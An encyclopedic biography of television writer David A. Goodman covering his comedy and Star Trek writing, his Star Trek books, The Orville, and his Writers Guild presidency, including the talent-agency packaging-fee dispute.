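# David A. Goodman: television writer, Writers Guild of America West president and 2023 contract negotiator

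## Television comedy and film writing since 1988

David A. Goodman (born 1962) is an American television writer and producer. He has worked mostly in comedy since 1988, when *The Golden Girls* hired him as a staff writer. He is best known for the Fox animated series *Family Guy*, where he was head writer for more than a hundred episodes. He was president of his union, the Writers Guild of America West (WGA West), from 2017 to 2021. In 2023 he co-chaired the committee that negotiated one of the first union contracts to regulate generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that is trained on large amounts of existing work to produce text, images or other content.

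Goodman, a comedy writer, came to negotiate over AI because the guild sends working writers to the bargaining table. He has served on its board since 2006, according to the Writers Guild of America West's official biography, *David A. Goodman*. The writers' contract came up for renewal in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Goodman also had a personal stake. In *Five Hollywood writers discuss AI’s impact on their careers* (2024), a set of interviews by Brookings, a Washington research institute, he said he had always relied on the companies' need for writers and would be out of a job without it.

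### The job ladder, the guild contract and residuals

Most American series employ a group of writers, called the writers' room, to work out the stories together and rewrite one another's scripts. A room can have from two to 20 people, according to Brookings' *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* (2024), and about a dozen was common in the era of broadcast television. Newcomers often start as assistants. The first job the WGA covers is staff writer, and a writer who keeps finding work moves up through story editor and several grades of producer to executive producer. The senior writer-producer in charge of a series is the showrunner.

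Producer titles can confuse outsiders, since most of these "producers" are writers. In *David A. Goodman Interview*, published by the entertainment site Courageous Nerd in July 2022, Goodman explained that his executive producer credit mainly reflects seniority. On some shows he is heavily involved in casting, and on others he is a senior writer with the title. He rose through the ranks almost one step at a time. He was a staff writer and story editor on *The Golden Girls*, executive story editor on two sitcoms of the early 1990s, co-producer of *Flying Blind* in 1993, a supervising producer by 1995, and later co-executive producer and then executive producer of *Family Guy*.

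The WGA West and its sister union, the Writers Guild of America East, bargain jointly for about 11,500 writers. They normally negotiate a new contract, the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA), every three years with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents more than 350 producers, including Disney, Netflix and Amazon. The MBA sets minimum pay, and established writers can ask for more. Brookings gives the minimum for a staff writer as $4,362 a week before fees and taxes, and about twice that for a writer-producer. A film writer earns at least just over $160,000 for an original screenplay for a high-budget film.

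A television writer's weekly pay stops when a season ends or a network cancels the show. Residuals cover part of the gap by paying the writer when a film or episode is reused, for example when a cable channel reruns it or a streaming service licenses it. Goodman has credits on more than 20 series but still had periods of unemployment. He told Brookings that residual checks occasionally arrived during those periods and helped support his family until the next job. He connected this to his childhood in New York, where his mother raised him alone on a social worker's income. He gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how much of the gap the checks filled.

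### From Chicago to *The Golden Girls*

Goodman came from a family of academics and went to the University of Chicago intending to become a political scientist, but by his own account he lacked the intellect for it. O’Neill (2006) writes in *Into the bowels of comedy*, a profile for the university's alumni magazine, that Goodman gave as much thought to the police drama *Hill Street Blues* and the last episode of *M\*A\*S\*H* as to Machiavelli. He graduated in 1984, went home to New York and took a job in subsidiary rights at the publisher Simon & Schuster.

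Goodman knew nobody who wrote for television. He told Courageous Nerd that the career began to seem possible when he learned that someone his age had worked for the late-night host David Letterman, and he started looking for jobs that might bring him connections. He made one with Gloria Banta, a writer whose credits included *The Mary Tyler Moore Show* and *Rhoda*.

Accounts of how Goodman joined *The Golden Girls* differ slightly. In O'Neill's version, he met Banta while working at Simon & Schuster, she encouraged him to try sitcoms, and he wrote a spec script for the show, which is a sample episode that a writer produces without pay to show what he can do. In Goodman's own later version, he became Banta's assistant, and she submitted work he had written with a partner. The two versions are compatible, but Goodman gives more of the credit to other people in his. He was 25 and had been, in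 his words, "essentially a secretary" when he joined the staff of the top-ten comedy about four older women. The age gap did not trouble him because he thought the characters talked like men in their twenties.

During the 1990s Goodman worked on the short-lived series *Babes*, *Flesh 'n' Blood*, *Rhythm & Blues*, *Flying Blind*, *Pig Sty* and *Stark Raving Mad*. He joked to O'Neill that he had become "kind of the comedy pallbearer". He also wrote scripts for the longer-running *Wings* and *Dream On*. He remembered *Flying Blind* fondly. Of all the characters he had written for, he identified most with its hero, a nerdy Jewish man from the New York suburbs with a very downtown girlfriend.

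### *Family Guy*

Seth MacFarlane created *Family Guy*, which follows Peter and Lois Griffin, their three children and their talking dog in a fictional Rhode Island town. Fox launched it on January 31, 1999, straight after the Super Bowl, to about 21 million viewers. O'Neill writes that Goodman joined the writers in 1999, but Goodman told Courageous Nerd that MacFarlane hired him in "I think 2000". The later date fits his credits better, since he still had a story credit on *Stark Raving Mad* in 2000 and his *Family Guy* credits begin in 2001.

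Fox had already moved *Family Guy* to Thursdays at 8 p.m., against NBC's *Friends*, and the audience had fallen to about five million. The network cancelled the show a few weeks into its third season, and the staff sent out résumés while the remaining episodes aired. Goodman went on to write for *Futurama*, another animated comedy, and *Star Trek: Enterprise*. Fans petitioned Fox without success, but the network later changed its mind because DVDs of the old episodes sold in record numbers and ratings for the Cartoon Network reruns rose sharply. The writers returned to work in April 2004, and Goodman soon became executive producer and head writer.

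Two years later he and MacFarlane had 15 writers, and an episode could take up to a year to get from first draft to broadcast. One writer drafted the script and kept the credit, but everybody worked on it. In GamesRadar's *Family Guy Star Trek Interview Part Two*, from March 2009, Goodman gave the example of an episode by Danny Smith, who had supplied many of the original story ideas. Goodman helped figure out the story and pitched jokes with the rest of the staff, as he did on every episode. His handful of credited scripts is therefore a poor measure of how much of the show he shaped, and it is impossible to pick out his jokes.

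In Bakadesuyo's *Three secrets to creativity you can learn from a writer*, Andrew Goldberg, another writer on the series, described how the staff rewrote scripts. A main room of writers went through the script. When they reached a gag that stood apart from the story, such as a flashback, they sent four or five people away for a couple of hours to write different versions, called "alts". The group then pitched them all, and the funniest went into the script. Three or four rooms might be working at once, while most sitcoms had one or two. Goldberg said this was because each episode had so many jokes. MacFarlane told Fox News that the table read, where the cast reads the script aloud, then caught jokes that didn't work.

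*Family Guy*'s actors recorded their lines before the artists animated them, because the artists drew to the voices. If one actor was late, the artists drew other characters first. Goodman told GamesRadar that guest stars caused little delay, since most could record their lines in five or ten minutes. Complicated action and computer-generated effects, such as those in the *Star Wars* parody *Blue Harvest*, took much longer.

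The schedule called for 22 episodes a year, and Goodman said it was getting harder to find subjects the show had not already covered. Even a popular running gag needed a new turn each time. Peter's most recent fight with a giant chicken had ended with the two going out to dinner, and the writers were holding off on another until they could top that ending. Goodman was also happy to break the show's rules for a laugh, and mentioned a coming episode with only two characters, the baby Stewie and the dog Brian.

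Goodman's view of television writing is more old-fashioned than the show's reputation might suggest. He told Courageous Nerd that the secret, in animation or live action, is to make the audience feel for the characters. A cartoon can go to crazy places, but viewers have to still be engaged when it comes back. He also thinks a cartoon needs more plot, because drawn characters are less interesting to look at than people. This view is in some tension with a process that assigned free-standing gags to separate rooms, and with Goldberg's description of *Family Guy* as a joke-driven show. Perhaps the two views describe different parts of the job, since the alts filled slots in a story that Goodman said he worked on with the whole staff. He told O'Neill that a writer who enjoys the process is probably writing a bad script.

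Running the show also meant arguing about what Fox could air. The Parents Television Council, a campaign group, named *Family Guy* one of the worst shows of 2005 for children. The writers made an episode in which Peter starts his own television station after a crackdown by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting. The episode includes a song about how stuffy the censors are.

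In 2006, Goodman told O'Neill that dealing with the FCC's guidelines was "a negotiation without clear parameters". *Family Guy* could not show a character sitting on a toilet, yet the CBS crime drama *CSI* showed decapitations, which he considered far more traumatic, in the same 9 p.m. slot. He agreed with the Council that *Family Guy* was unsuitable for children, and his own, then nine and six, had never seen it. But he thought parents were responsible for keeping children from watching it, and that those who shared the Council's view should follow its advice and turn the television off. He then laughed and asked whether this sounded like "one huge rationalization".

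It was a fair question, and the comparison with *CSI* suggests an uneven standard, but a critic could accept the comparison and ask for stricter limits on *CSI*. The show did have a young audience and was often number one among teenagers. Acosta (2026), in *Jewish actors enliven animated ‘Family Guy’ TV series*, recalls that her twins, at about five, were drawn to the show because it was a cartoon, and that she and her husband changed the channel. This was the remedy Goodman recommended, and it worked because the parents were in the room.

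*Family Guy* was still running in July 2026, with Rich Appel as showrunner. In TheWrap's *‘Family Guy’ Bosses on Finding the Right Story for 450th Episode*, Appel called the censors in Fox's standards department reasonable. Goodman's earlier complaints were about a different body, the FCC.

### Later series and films

Goodman left the head writer's job in 2011 to run *Allen Gregory*, an animated Fox comedy with Jonah Hill, which the network soon cancelled. He then became an executive producer of *American Dad*, another MacFarlane series, and of the animated *Murder Police* (2013). He continued to write occasional episodes of *Family Guy*, including "V Is for Mystery" (2018), which cast Stewie and Brian as Sherlock Holmes and Watson. In the Television Academy's feature *A Dog and a Baby Walk Into …* (2019), Appel described Holmes as a longtime favorite of Goodman's and teased him about how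 little it would mean to a young audience. From 2017 Goodman's main television job was *The Orville*, MacFarlane's science fiction series.

His first films were for a much younger audience than *Family Guy*'s. *Fred: The Movie* (2010) and its 2011 sequel featured Fred Figglehorn, a boy from a YouTube series. *Honor Society*, released on Paramount+ on July 29, 2022, was a more personal script. Honor Rose, a high school senior desperate to leave her small town, needs a guidance counselor's recommendation to get into Harvard. He will recommend only one student, so she sets out to sabotage her three rivals. Throughout the film she talks to the camera in a different voice from the one she uses with friends and family. Solzy at the Movies' *Honor Society* (2022), a favorable review, traces the script to Goodman's experience of watching his daughter apply to college, and links the scenes where Honor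 and a rival bond over *Doctor Who* to his interest in science fiction. The reviewer was surprised that a *Family Guy* producer had written it.

The film won Goodman a Writers Guild Award. Writers Guild of America East's *The 75th Annual Writers Guild Awards* lists it as the winner among television and new media films, ahead of four others including *Weird: The Al Yankovic Story*. The guilds give the award, and Goodman had recently helped lead one of them.

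Matthew Scott Kane created Goodman's next series, the horror comedy *Hysteria!*, and had already written the pilot when Goodman joined him as showrunner, according to Bloody Disgusting's *How the “Hysteria!” Showrunners Found the Balance Between Horror and Comedy*. It is set in a small Michigan town around 1989, during the "Satanic panic", when many Americans feared that devil worshippers were preying on the young. After a popular quarterback disappears, a band of high school outcasts exploit the scare by posing as Satanists. Kane told The Pop Insider that the 2023 writers' strike halted the show just as production was about to start in Atlanta. Goodman was co-chairing the guilds' negotiating committee at the time. Peacock, NBCUniversal's streaming service, released the series on October 18, 2024.

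The subject was close to his old quarrel with the Parents Television Council. In The Geekiary's *Interview with ‘HYSTERIA!’ Writers Matthew Scott Kane and David A. Goodman*, he said such fears come in cycles, and listed rock and roll and bikers in the 1950s, hippies in the 1960s and Charles Manson in the 1970s. He said that parents wonder whether their teenagers are getting into trouble, that they usually are, and that the show is largely about how that fear gets out of proportion. He named Rod Serling, creator of *The Twilight Zone*, as his main influence in horror, because Serling always had a point to make in his episodes.

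Goodman has also written comics for the publisher Dark Horse. The podcast Mission Log: The Orville (2024) featured two of them: *Space Job*, a science fiction comedy, and *The Masked Macher*, about a Hollywood underdog who becomes a masked wrestling star. ("Macher" is Yiddish for a big shot.)

Meanwhile he had returned to *Futurama*, for which he had written a *Star Trek* parody in 2002. After Hulu revived the series, he told Courageous Nerd in July 2022 that he was working on a new script for it. He wrote three episodes of the revival, "Related to Items You've Viewed" (2023), "The Temp" (2024) and "The Trouble with Truffles" (2025). In the same interview, he said that writing for other people's characters no longer daunted him in itself, but that he still worried about whether the script was good and whether the person who had hired him would hear the show's voice in it.

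## Star Trek parody, Star Trek scripts and books, and The Orville

In high school, Goodman read *The Making of Star Trek*, learned that people wrote television for a living, and decided to do the same, he says in StarTrek.com's *Interview With Federation Author David A. Goodman*. He was already a devoted fan of the series, which follows Captain James T. Kirk and the starship *Enterprise* as they serve the United Federation of Planets, a future republic of many worlds. NBC had dropped the show in 1969, but in the mid-1970s reruns aired every night at six. Goodman told the entertainment site Hypable that his mother served dinner at five to six, so he learned to eat in five minutes. He went to his first *Star Trek* convention in 1975, at age 12.

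### "Where No Fan Has Gone Before"

When Goodman joined *Futurama*, a comedy about life in the 31st century, its writers were already discussing an episode featuring William Shatner and Leonard Nimoy, who played Kirk and his first officer, Spock. In the original idea, the two actors were giants fighting over New New York. David X. Cohen, the head writer, decided to make a full *Star Trek* homage instead. He gave the script to Goodman because he was the biggest *Star Trek* fan on a staff of fans, though he had been there only about a week.

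The staff worked out the new story together. In it, *Star Trek* is banned because its fans once started a war, and the original actors, who survive as living heads, have left Earth. The *Futurama* crew find them held captive by Melllvar, a gaseous alien who is the ultimate fan. Goodman had two weeks to write the script. He spent the first week on jury duty and broke his ankle on the first day of the second week, but he still called it the most fun he had ever had writing a script. In TrekNews.net's *Interview With David A. Goodman on "Star Trek Federation"* (2013), he said he wanted as many *Star Trek* references as possible without losing viewers who did not know the show.

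Shatner, Nimoy, Nichelle Nichols, George Takei and Walter Koenig played themselves. James Doohan, who had played the engineer Scotty, refused, so the writers invented a substitute called Welshie and killed him off. DeForest Kelley, who had played the ship's doctor, had died in 1999, and his character appears without lines. Shatner and Nimoy recorded together, which is unusual in animation, and Goodman and Cohen directed them. The recordings are Goodman's most prized possession. Fox broadcast the episode on April 21, 2002. It was nominated for a Nebula Award, a major science fiction prize, but lost to *The Lord of the Rings: The Two Towers*.

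### *Star Trek: Enterprise*

After Fox cancelled *Futurama*, Goodman could not find a job on a comedy and pressed his agent for a meeting at *Star Trek: Enterprise* (2001–2005), a prequel about a starship *Enterprise* that flew a century before Kirk's. Its creators, Rick Berman and Brannon Braga, wanted a lighter show and were open to hiring a comedy writer. Goodman had been reading interviews with Braga for about ten years. At the job interview he repeated Braga's opinions back to him, and Braga liked what he heard.

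According to SlashFilm's *How Firefly And Futurama Changed The Fate Of Star Trek*, which draws on the oral history *The Fifty-Year Mission*, Braga had first offered the job to his friend Jose Molina, whose work he admired. The studio's business office made a low offer without telling Braga, and Molina thought his friend was hiring him out of pity. He was about to accept anyway when Tim Minear offered him a place on *Firefly*, Joss Whedon's new space series. Goodman had also interviewed for *Firefly* but did not get the job. His agent made sure Braga knew about that interview, and Braga, who wanted some revenge on *Firefly* for taking Molina, hired Goodman. Goodman says he owes Molina his *Star Trek* career. The *Futurama* script also helped, because two writers who sat in on Goodman's interview with Braga had seen the episode, though Braga had not.

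Goodman was a consulting producer on 43 episodes in the second and third seasons. Berman and Braga ran the series, so a guild page that calls Goodman the showrunner is wrong. As he explained in GeekMom's *David A. Goodman on Star Trek Federation* (2012), his job was to help the other writers find stories and "break" them, which means laying out the scenes before one writer drafts the script. On his own episodes he also advised on casting and worked with the director and the design and effects staff.

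Goodman has a writing credit on four *Star Trek* episodes. He happily admits that the first, "Precious Cargo", is one of the most hated in the franchise. In *Star Trek Federation*, an interview with Walker for the fan site TrekCore, he blamed himself for much of what went wrong, though he added that his script, which was also bad, was not the one that aired. He said he was new to the staff and had never written hour-long television. The second excuse is doubtful, because he had been an executive producer of *Team Knight Rider*, an hour-long action series, in the 1990s.

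"Judgment", written with Taylor Elmore, was much closer to what he had wanted to do. It is about the Klingons, the Federation's old enemies. In the 1960s series they were mostly scheming villains, but *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–1994) made them proud warriors with a code of honor. In "Judgment", a Klingon court tries Jonathan Archer, captain of the *Enterprise*, for helping rebels. His elderly advocate remembers when warriors did not dominate Klingon society. Goodman told Walker that he was trying to show a culture in a crisis that would produce the Klingons of Kirk's time, while the values of the later Klingons survived under the surface. He put in as many references to the *Next Generation* Klingons as he could, and most of them stayed. He is very proud of the episode but concedes that many viewers had problems with it. He later used the same method for a whole book, inventing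 history to reconcile portrayals that do not match.

He wrote "North Star" alone. The producers wanted a story they could use if the third season's main plot, a conflict with aliens called the Xindi, did not work out. Goodman pitched a planet where aliens had left a wagon train they kidnapped from the 1880s, and Berman approved the story without notes. Goodman has called it his favorite episode of the series but admitted that fans don't really like it. Viewers much preferred "The Forgotten", about the crew's grief for shipmates killed in the Xindi conflict. Goodman wrote half of that script and gives a lot of the credit to Chris Black, who wrote the other half.

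*Enterprise* ended after four seasons, while the three series before it each ran for seven. Goodman thinks the premise was part of the problem. The show kept the format of its predecessors and had to fit between events that other films and series had already established. Fans wanted to see old aliens and learn how the Federation began, but he doubted that a new audience would care. He says this in hindsight and cites no viewing figures. He also thinks these constraints still allowed for great episodes, and gave Walker his colleagues' "Similitude" and "Twilight" as examples.

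### A history of the Federation

In 2011 the CBS division that licensed *Star Trek* merchandise asked Goodman to write a history of the Federation as if it had really happened. Dave Rossi, a colleague from *Enterprise*, had recommended him. CBS wanted a coffee-table book with reproductions of treaties, letters and other documents, and thought a television writer could give each one its own voice. Goodman had never written a book and kept expecting somebody to notice his inexperience. He had from October until the end of January to finish it, while also running *Allen Gregory*.

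*Star Trek Federation: The First 150 Years* came out in December 2012 and came with a pedestal that plays a greeting from George Takei as Admiral Sulu. Goodman's main rule was to contradict nothing in the filmed canon, the events in the series and films that *Star Trek*'s owners treat as established. This was hard because the original writers thought about one episode at a time. In Entertainment Weekly's *'Star Trek' book, 'Federation'* (2012), he gave the example of a 1960s mystery in which only nine people know what a planet's governor looks like, a premise that worked for the mystery but made no sense as history.

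Goodman could sometimes resolve a contradiction by adding consequences. As he recalled it, Captain Jean-Luc Picard of *The Next Generation* mentions that a disastrous first contact with the Klingons led to the Prime Directive, the Federation's rule against interfering with other societies. But the first episode of *Enterprise* shows that meeting, and it seems to go fairly well. In Goodman's version, the meeting goes as shown but later causes serious trouble, which leads to the rule.

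He was less satisfied with his answer on cloaking devices, which make ships invisible. Kirk's crew have clearly never seen one when they meet the Romulans, another hostile power, yet the crew of *Enterprise* keep running into invisible ships a hundred years earlier. Goodman told GeekMom that he liked his explanation but that nothing short of amnesia would fully resolve the problem. He had helped cause the inconsistency, and jokingly counted himself among the "idiots" on the *Enterprise* staff.

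The Romulan War gave Goodman the most freedom and pleasure because the series had established so little about it. They had established that no human saw a Romulan during the war. In TrekCore's *Star Trek Federation* (2012), Goodman explained that the whole war therefore had to take place in space, because if soldiers had fought on planets, somebody would have found a Romulan body. He filled in the rest from his reading of military history, especially about the Second World War. One of the book's illustrations is a propaganda poster in the style of "Loose Lips Sink Ships", warning that you may be talking to a Romulan.

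He also had to decide where the Battle of Cheron took place. *The Next Generation* mentions the battle, and an episode of the original series features a planet called Cheron, but nobody had said whether they were the same place. Goodman noticed that a character from the planet has an invisible ship, took this as a link to the Romulans, and decided the two were the same. He considers the link canon, but it is an inference, and a fairly weak one given how many other invisible ships he had to explain.

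Goodman and CBS disagreed over Khan Noonien Singh, a genetically engineered tyrant who, according to the original series, ruled a quarter of the world in the 1990s. Goodman wanted to leave this out because readers had lived through that decade and would stop believing in the book. CBS insisted on including it. He resolved the problem with a footnote involving time travel, which became his favorite thing in the book.

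Reviewers generally found the history coherent. PopMatters' *Prepare Yourself for Transport* credits Goodman with the first comprehensive and coherent narrative of *Star Trek*'s past, but finds that the book's design detracts from it. NerdSpan's *Bookworms* complains that *Enterprise* gets too much space and suspects that Goodman favored his old show. The reason may be source material rather than favoritism, since *Enterprise* covered the years before the Federation in more detail than any other series. Goodman struggled with that chapter, and his editor said the first draft read like a Wikipedia entry.

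In *Mrs. Gandhi* (2012), an essay for his university's alumni magazine, he admitted that the book contained a few mistakes he had left himself no time to fix. The title comes from a college paper he wrote overnight, in which he called Gandhi's wife "Mrs. Gandhi" because he could not find her name at three in the morning. He wrote that every job since had followed the same pattern of delay, panic and small errors.

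### The Kirk and Picard autobiographies

Rossi also suggested the next book, *The Autobiography of James T. Kirk* (2015), a memoir in Kirk's voice with Goodman as its "editor". *Federation* had been a collection of small stories, but this book needed a coherent account of one life. Goodman found his theme in the film *Star Trek II: The Wrath of Khan*, where Kirk has a grown son he did not raise. He told Hypable that this made Kirk an absent father throughout the original series and gave new meaning to his scenes with children and young officers. In the book, Kirk and the ship's doctor, Leonard McCoy, don't much like each other until they discover that they have both left a child behind.

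Goodman put the most work into Starfleet Academy, where Kirk trains as an officer, because its portrayal on screen had always disappointed him. He read memoirs and biographies of American generals and watched episodes of *West Point*, a 1950s series that *Star Trek*'s creator, Gene Roddenberry, had written for. His academy is harsher than the rest of the Federation because its graduates have to be able to follow orders. He also changed the emotional effect of a famous episode in which Kirk lets a woman he loves die to preserve history. In the book, Kirk regrets the decision for the rest of his life, and it affects all his later romances.

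Kirkus Reviews gave *The Autobiography of James T. Kirk* a starred review, praising how it weaves scattered moments into a moving story and saying that newcomers could enjoy it. The reviewer singled out Kirk's relationship with his son and an afterword in which Spock writes that Kirk's real children were his crew.

*The Autobiography of Jean-Luc Picard* (2017) applies the same method to a more reserved man. Picard grows up on a French vineyard with a father who cannot express his feelings, and spends much of the book looking for a substitute. Goodman based this on "Family", a *Next Generation* episode in which Picard goes home and breaks down in front of his brother. The show's writers often introduced old acquaintances of Picard's, and Goodman tells the stories behind these friendships. When the Borg, a race of cyborgs, later capture Picard and force him to attack a Federation fleet, he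 knows many of the people in it. The book also follows his life past the last *Next Generation* film.

Reviewers disagreed sharply about the Picard book. TrekMovie's *'The Autobiography of Jean-Luc Picard' Adds New Life To Star Trek* (2017) recommends it highly, and its reviewer cried at some scenes with Beverly Crusher, the doctor Picard loves. TrekCore also liked the treatment of Crusher but thought Goodman tried too hard to fit in as many characters as possible. Kirkus Reviews' *The Autobiography of Jean Luc Picard* calls it "utterly lifeless in comparison" with Kirk's. Its reviewer objects that Picard's years on the *Enterprise* take up less than a fifth of the text, that he is too free with his emotions, and that his unease around children has turned into loathing.

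All three reviews mention that most of Picard's other romances are missing. Their deeper disagreement is over whether a painful childhood explains Picard or makes him a different character. Kirkus had liked the same approach in the Kirk book, so the format alone can't explain its criticism of the Picard book. Goodman wrote a footnote for the Picard book explaining why a Frenchman has an English accent, but somebody accidentally cut it during editing.

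### *The Orville*

By the time the Picard book appeared, Goodman was working on *The Orville*, created by and starring Seth MacFarlane. The series premiered on Fox in September 2017 and moved to Hulu for its third season in 2022. Goodman was president of the WGA West for most of that time. The show follows the crew of an exploratory spaceship under Captain Ed Mercer, whose first officer is his ex-wife, Kelly Grayson. Braga was an executive producer too, and the resemblance to *The Next Generation* was deliberate. Tor.com's *The Orville's "From Unknown Graves" Asks Us to Consider the Flawed Logic of Prejudice* (2022) recalls that people often dismissed the show as the most expensive fan production ever made, and says it is easy to see why.

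Goodman rejected the word "spoof" for *The Orville*. In TrekMovie's *Seth MacFarlane On How 'The Orville' Is Filling The Void*, he said that the danger in a spoof would not be real, whereas *The Orville* was meant to make viewers care whether its characters succeeded. Half the writers came from comedy and half from drama. After the first season, they cut back on the harder jokes because they had concluded that the audience was happy for the show to be serious. In Bleeding Cool's *'The Orville': EP David A. Goodman Talks Season 2, Season 3*, he said the show differed from *The Next Generation* in its characters' flaws. Society has improved by their time, but people still get jealous. Mercer takes a shuttle to spy on Grayson and her new boyfriend, which Goodman said Picard would never do.

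MacFarlane and Goodman came up with the Krill, a religious and reactionary spacefaring people, before Fox ordered the series. MacFarlane wrote the first five episodes, and Goodman then proposed and wrote the sixth, "Krill", which introduces them properly. In it, Mercer and his helmsman go undercover on a Krill ship and have to stop an attack without killing the children on board. Goodman told Courageous Nerd that he worked out the story with MacFarlane and the other writers, and that MacFarlane worked on every script, credited or not. Goodman saw his job as helping MacFarlane do his. He contributed ideas for every story and for the shape of the season, and MacFarlane sometimes asked for his opinion on casting or even on MacFarlane's own acting.

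Goodman wrote three more episodes, including "Deflectors" (2019), about an engineer from the Moclans, an almost entirely male species, who has to hide his attraction to women. He also wrote the second-season finale, "The Road Not Taken", which is set in an altered timeline where the Kaylon, a race of artificial beings, have conquered the galaxy because a younger Grayson refused a second date with Mercer. In CinemaBlend's *The Orville Producer Talks Comparisons To Star Trek*, Goodman conceded that the story of the two Kelly Graysons resembled a *Next Generation* episode, but said it resembled plenty of other science fiction too.

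His last script, "From Unknown Graves" (2022), shows the origin of the Kaylon, whose makers abused them before they rebelled. It also takes up an unresolved second-season story, in which Isaac, the Kaylon officer on the *Orville*, betrayed the crew and then changed sides. Goodman told TrekMovie in 2019 that the show had not yet dealt with the repercussions, and that this was a question for the third season.

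Goodman also wrote the *Orville* comics, which Dark Horse began publishing in July 2019 with art by David Cabeza. The first four issues take place between the first two seasons and begin with the crew examining a magnetar, a highly magnetic dead star. In *The Orville producer and writer David A. Goodman talks new comic adaptation*, he told Brooke (2019) that none of the stories were left over from television and that MacFarlane gave him almost complete freedom. He found the pacing very different from television. He also missed the actors, directors and craftspeople who improve a television script, since he and Cabeza did most of the work on the comics themselves.

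The comics led Goodman to create his own. Daily Star Trek News' *Dark Horse Comics Announces New Comic Series From Star Trek Writer* (November 2022) reported on his series *Space Job*, which takes place aboard the S.S. *Bush*, the worst posting in the fleet. Goodman also created *The Masked Macher*, which is set in the 1930s.

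## Union office and the dispute with talent agencies, 2006 to 2021

For about two of Goodman's four years as president, the WGA West was fighting Hollywood's talent agencies. He had joined the guild in 1988, and soon afterward a cousin who organized for the Communications Workers of America told him to be active in his union because "it's the one bureaucracy in your life that you can affect". It took him 14 years to follow the advice, he said in *2023 WGA Negotiating Committee Co-Chairs Chris Keyser and David A. Goodman*, an article in the guild's magazine, Written By. By then he had benefited from what earlier writers had won.

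Goodman joined the WGA West board in 2006 and won further terms in 2010 and 2012. He left in 2014, according to the WGA's awards site, and returned a year later as vice president. He beat Carl Gottlieb, a co-writer of *Jaws*, by 1,262 votes to 982 on a turnout of 27%, according to WGA West's *Writers Guild of America West Announces 2015 Officers and Board of Directors* (2015). In 2017 he ran for president unopposed, according to TheWrap's *‘Family Guy’ Exec Producer David A Goodman Elected President of WGA West*. The next contested presidential election was in 2019, five months into the agency dispute.

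### Lessons from 2007 and 2017

Goodman was on the board when the guilds began a 100-day strike in November 2007, mainly over pay for work distributed online. *100 Days That Changed Hollywood* (Ford and Rose, 2018) includes recollections from both sides. Goodman recalled that the companies said they did not yet know what the internet was, although Hulu went live a month after the strike ended. Barry Meyer, then chairman of Warner Bros., still thought it logical to wait three years and see. He admitted that the studios had made the same argument about home video and that this had hurt their credibility.

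The writers won the right to bargain over online work and a share of the revenue, but the strike divided them. In January 2008 the studios cancelled more than 40 writer-producers' deals. A group of well-off writers, nicknamed the Dirty 30, met privately to discuss how to end the strike, and some found flyers on their cars calling them traitors. Then the Directors Guild made its own deal, which weakened the writers' position.

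Chris Keyser, a co-creator of the drama *Party of Five*, was president of the WGA West from 2011 to 2015. In 2023 he said on Scriptnotes, John August's screenwriting podcast, that the 2007–08 strike had achieved its main goal but exposed a guild that was not unified. In the 2017 contract talks, the leaders asked members to authorize a strike in case the talks failed. Members did so, and the guilds reached a deal without striking. The main subjects were the writers' health plan and "span", which limits how long a studio can keep a television writer working for one payment. In Keyser's view, the vote also rebuilt the relationship between the leaders and the members. Two years later, the guild again held a vote before confronting the agencies.

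Goodman and Keyser had met during the strike, when Keyser was making political media for the guild. After Keyser became president, they had breakfast every six months, though Goodman says they mostly argued for the first two years. After Keyser's re-election, Goodman told him that he would achieve nothing without an agenda. Keyser told Written By that this was the most important conversation he had with any member in those years. He, Goodman and others then worked out an agenda that included the writers' relationship with their agents.

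### How a packaging fee worked

An agent finds work for a writer and negotiates pay above the union minimum, traditionally in return for 10% of the writer's earnings. With a packaging fee, the studio pays the agency instead, and the agency's clients on the show owe no commission. The practice began in radio and early television, when agencies assembled the talent and sponsors for a program. By 2019, an agency could collect the fee just for representing a show's creator. *No Conflict, No Interest* (2019), a report by WGA East and WGA West, estimates that almost 90% of scripted series in the 2016–17 season carried such fees.

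The usual formula was "3-3-10". The agency received 3% of the license fee (what a network pays for each episode) directly from the show's budget. It received another 3% if the show reached net profit, and 10% of the profits, defined more generously, for the life of the show. In a February 2019 speech to members, *Presentation by WGAW President David A. Goodman*, Goodman put the first 3% at $30,000 to $100,000 an episode.

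Suppose a network pays $1 million an episode for a ten-episode season, and the show later makes $20 million in profits. One of its writers earns $24,389 an episode and has no share of the profits. The writer's pay is the average for packaged shows in a study by United Talent Agency (UTA), which TheWrap reported in March 2019. The other figures are invented, but they put the upfront fee at the bottom of Goodman's range.

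| | Packaging fee | 10% commission from this writer |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's income during the season | $300,000 | $24,389 |
| Agency's later income | $300,000 deferred, plus $2 million | $0 |
| Writer's payment to the agency | $0 | $24,389 |
| Agency's gain if the writer gets a 10% raise | $0 | $2,439 |

The agency would need 13 such writers on the show to earn as much in commissions as from the upfront fee alone. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because an agency that takes a packaging fee also gives up commissions from the actors and directors it represents on the show.

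### The conflict of interest and the agencies' defense

The guild's case rested mostly on the last row of the table. Agents are fiduciaries, meaning the law requires them to put their clients' interests first, but an agency on a packaging fee earned nothing extra by winning a writer a raise. It could gain from lower pay, since lower costs meant higher profits to share. Meredith Stiehm, the creator of the crime series *Cold Case*, discovered her agency's fee of $75,000 an episode only when she was negotiating the seventh season's budget, which the network had asked her to cut by $500,000, according to Fortune (2019).

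The guilds' report also describes a 2011 lawsuit by the creators of the 1980s sitcom *Head of the Class* against Creative Artists Agency (CAA). The creators had asked CAA to get them a better definition of profits, and CAA said it could not. They later found that the agency had a better definition than theirs and had collected more than $12 million. The guilds chose these cases to make their point, so the cases show that the conflict occurred in practice but not how often agents neglected their clients.

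Goodman also objected that CAA, UTA and William Morris Endeavor (WME) had begun producing films and series themselves. "If your agent is your employer, you don't have an agent," he told members.

Karen Stuart, head of the Association of Talent Agents (ATA), defended the agencies at a bargaining session in March 2019. In *Opening Remarks by Karen Stuart* (2019), she argued that writers should be free to choose packaging and offered them more disclosure and more say. She said agency-owned production companies created jobs while the studios were merging. She also said that without packaging, writers would have owed $49 million in commissions for the 2017–18 season, and all artists together would have owed $110 million. According to UTA's study, its writers earned 16% more on packaged shows than on others.

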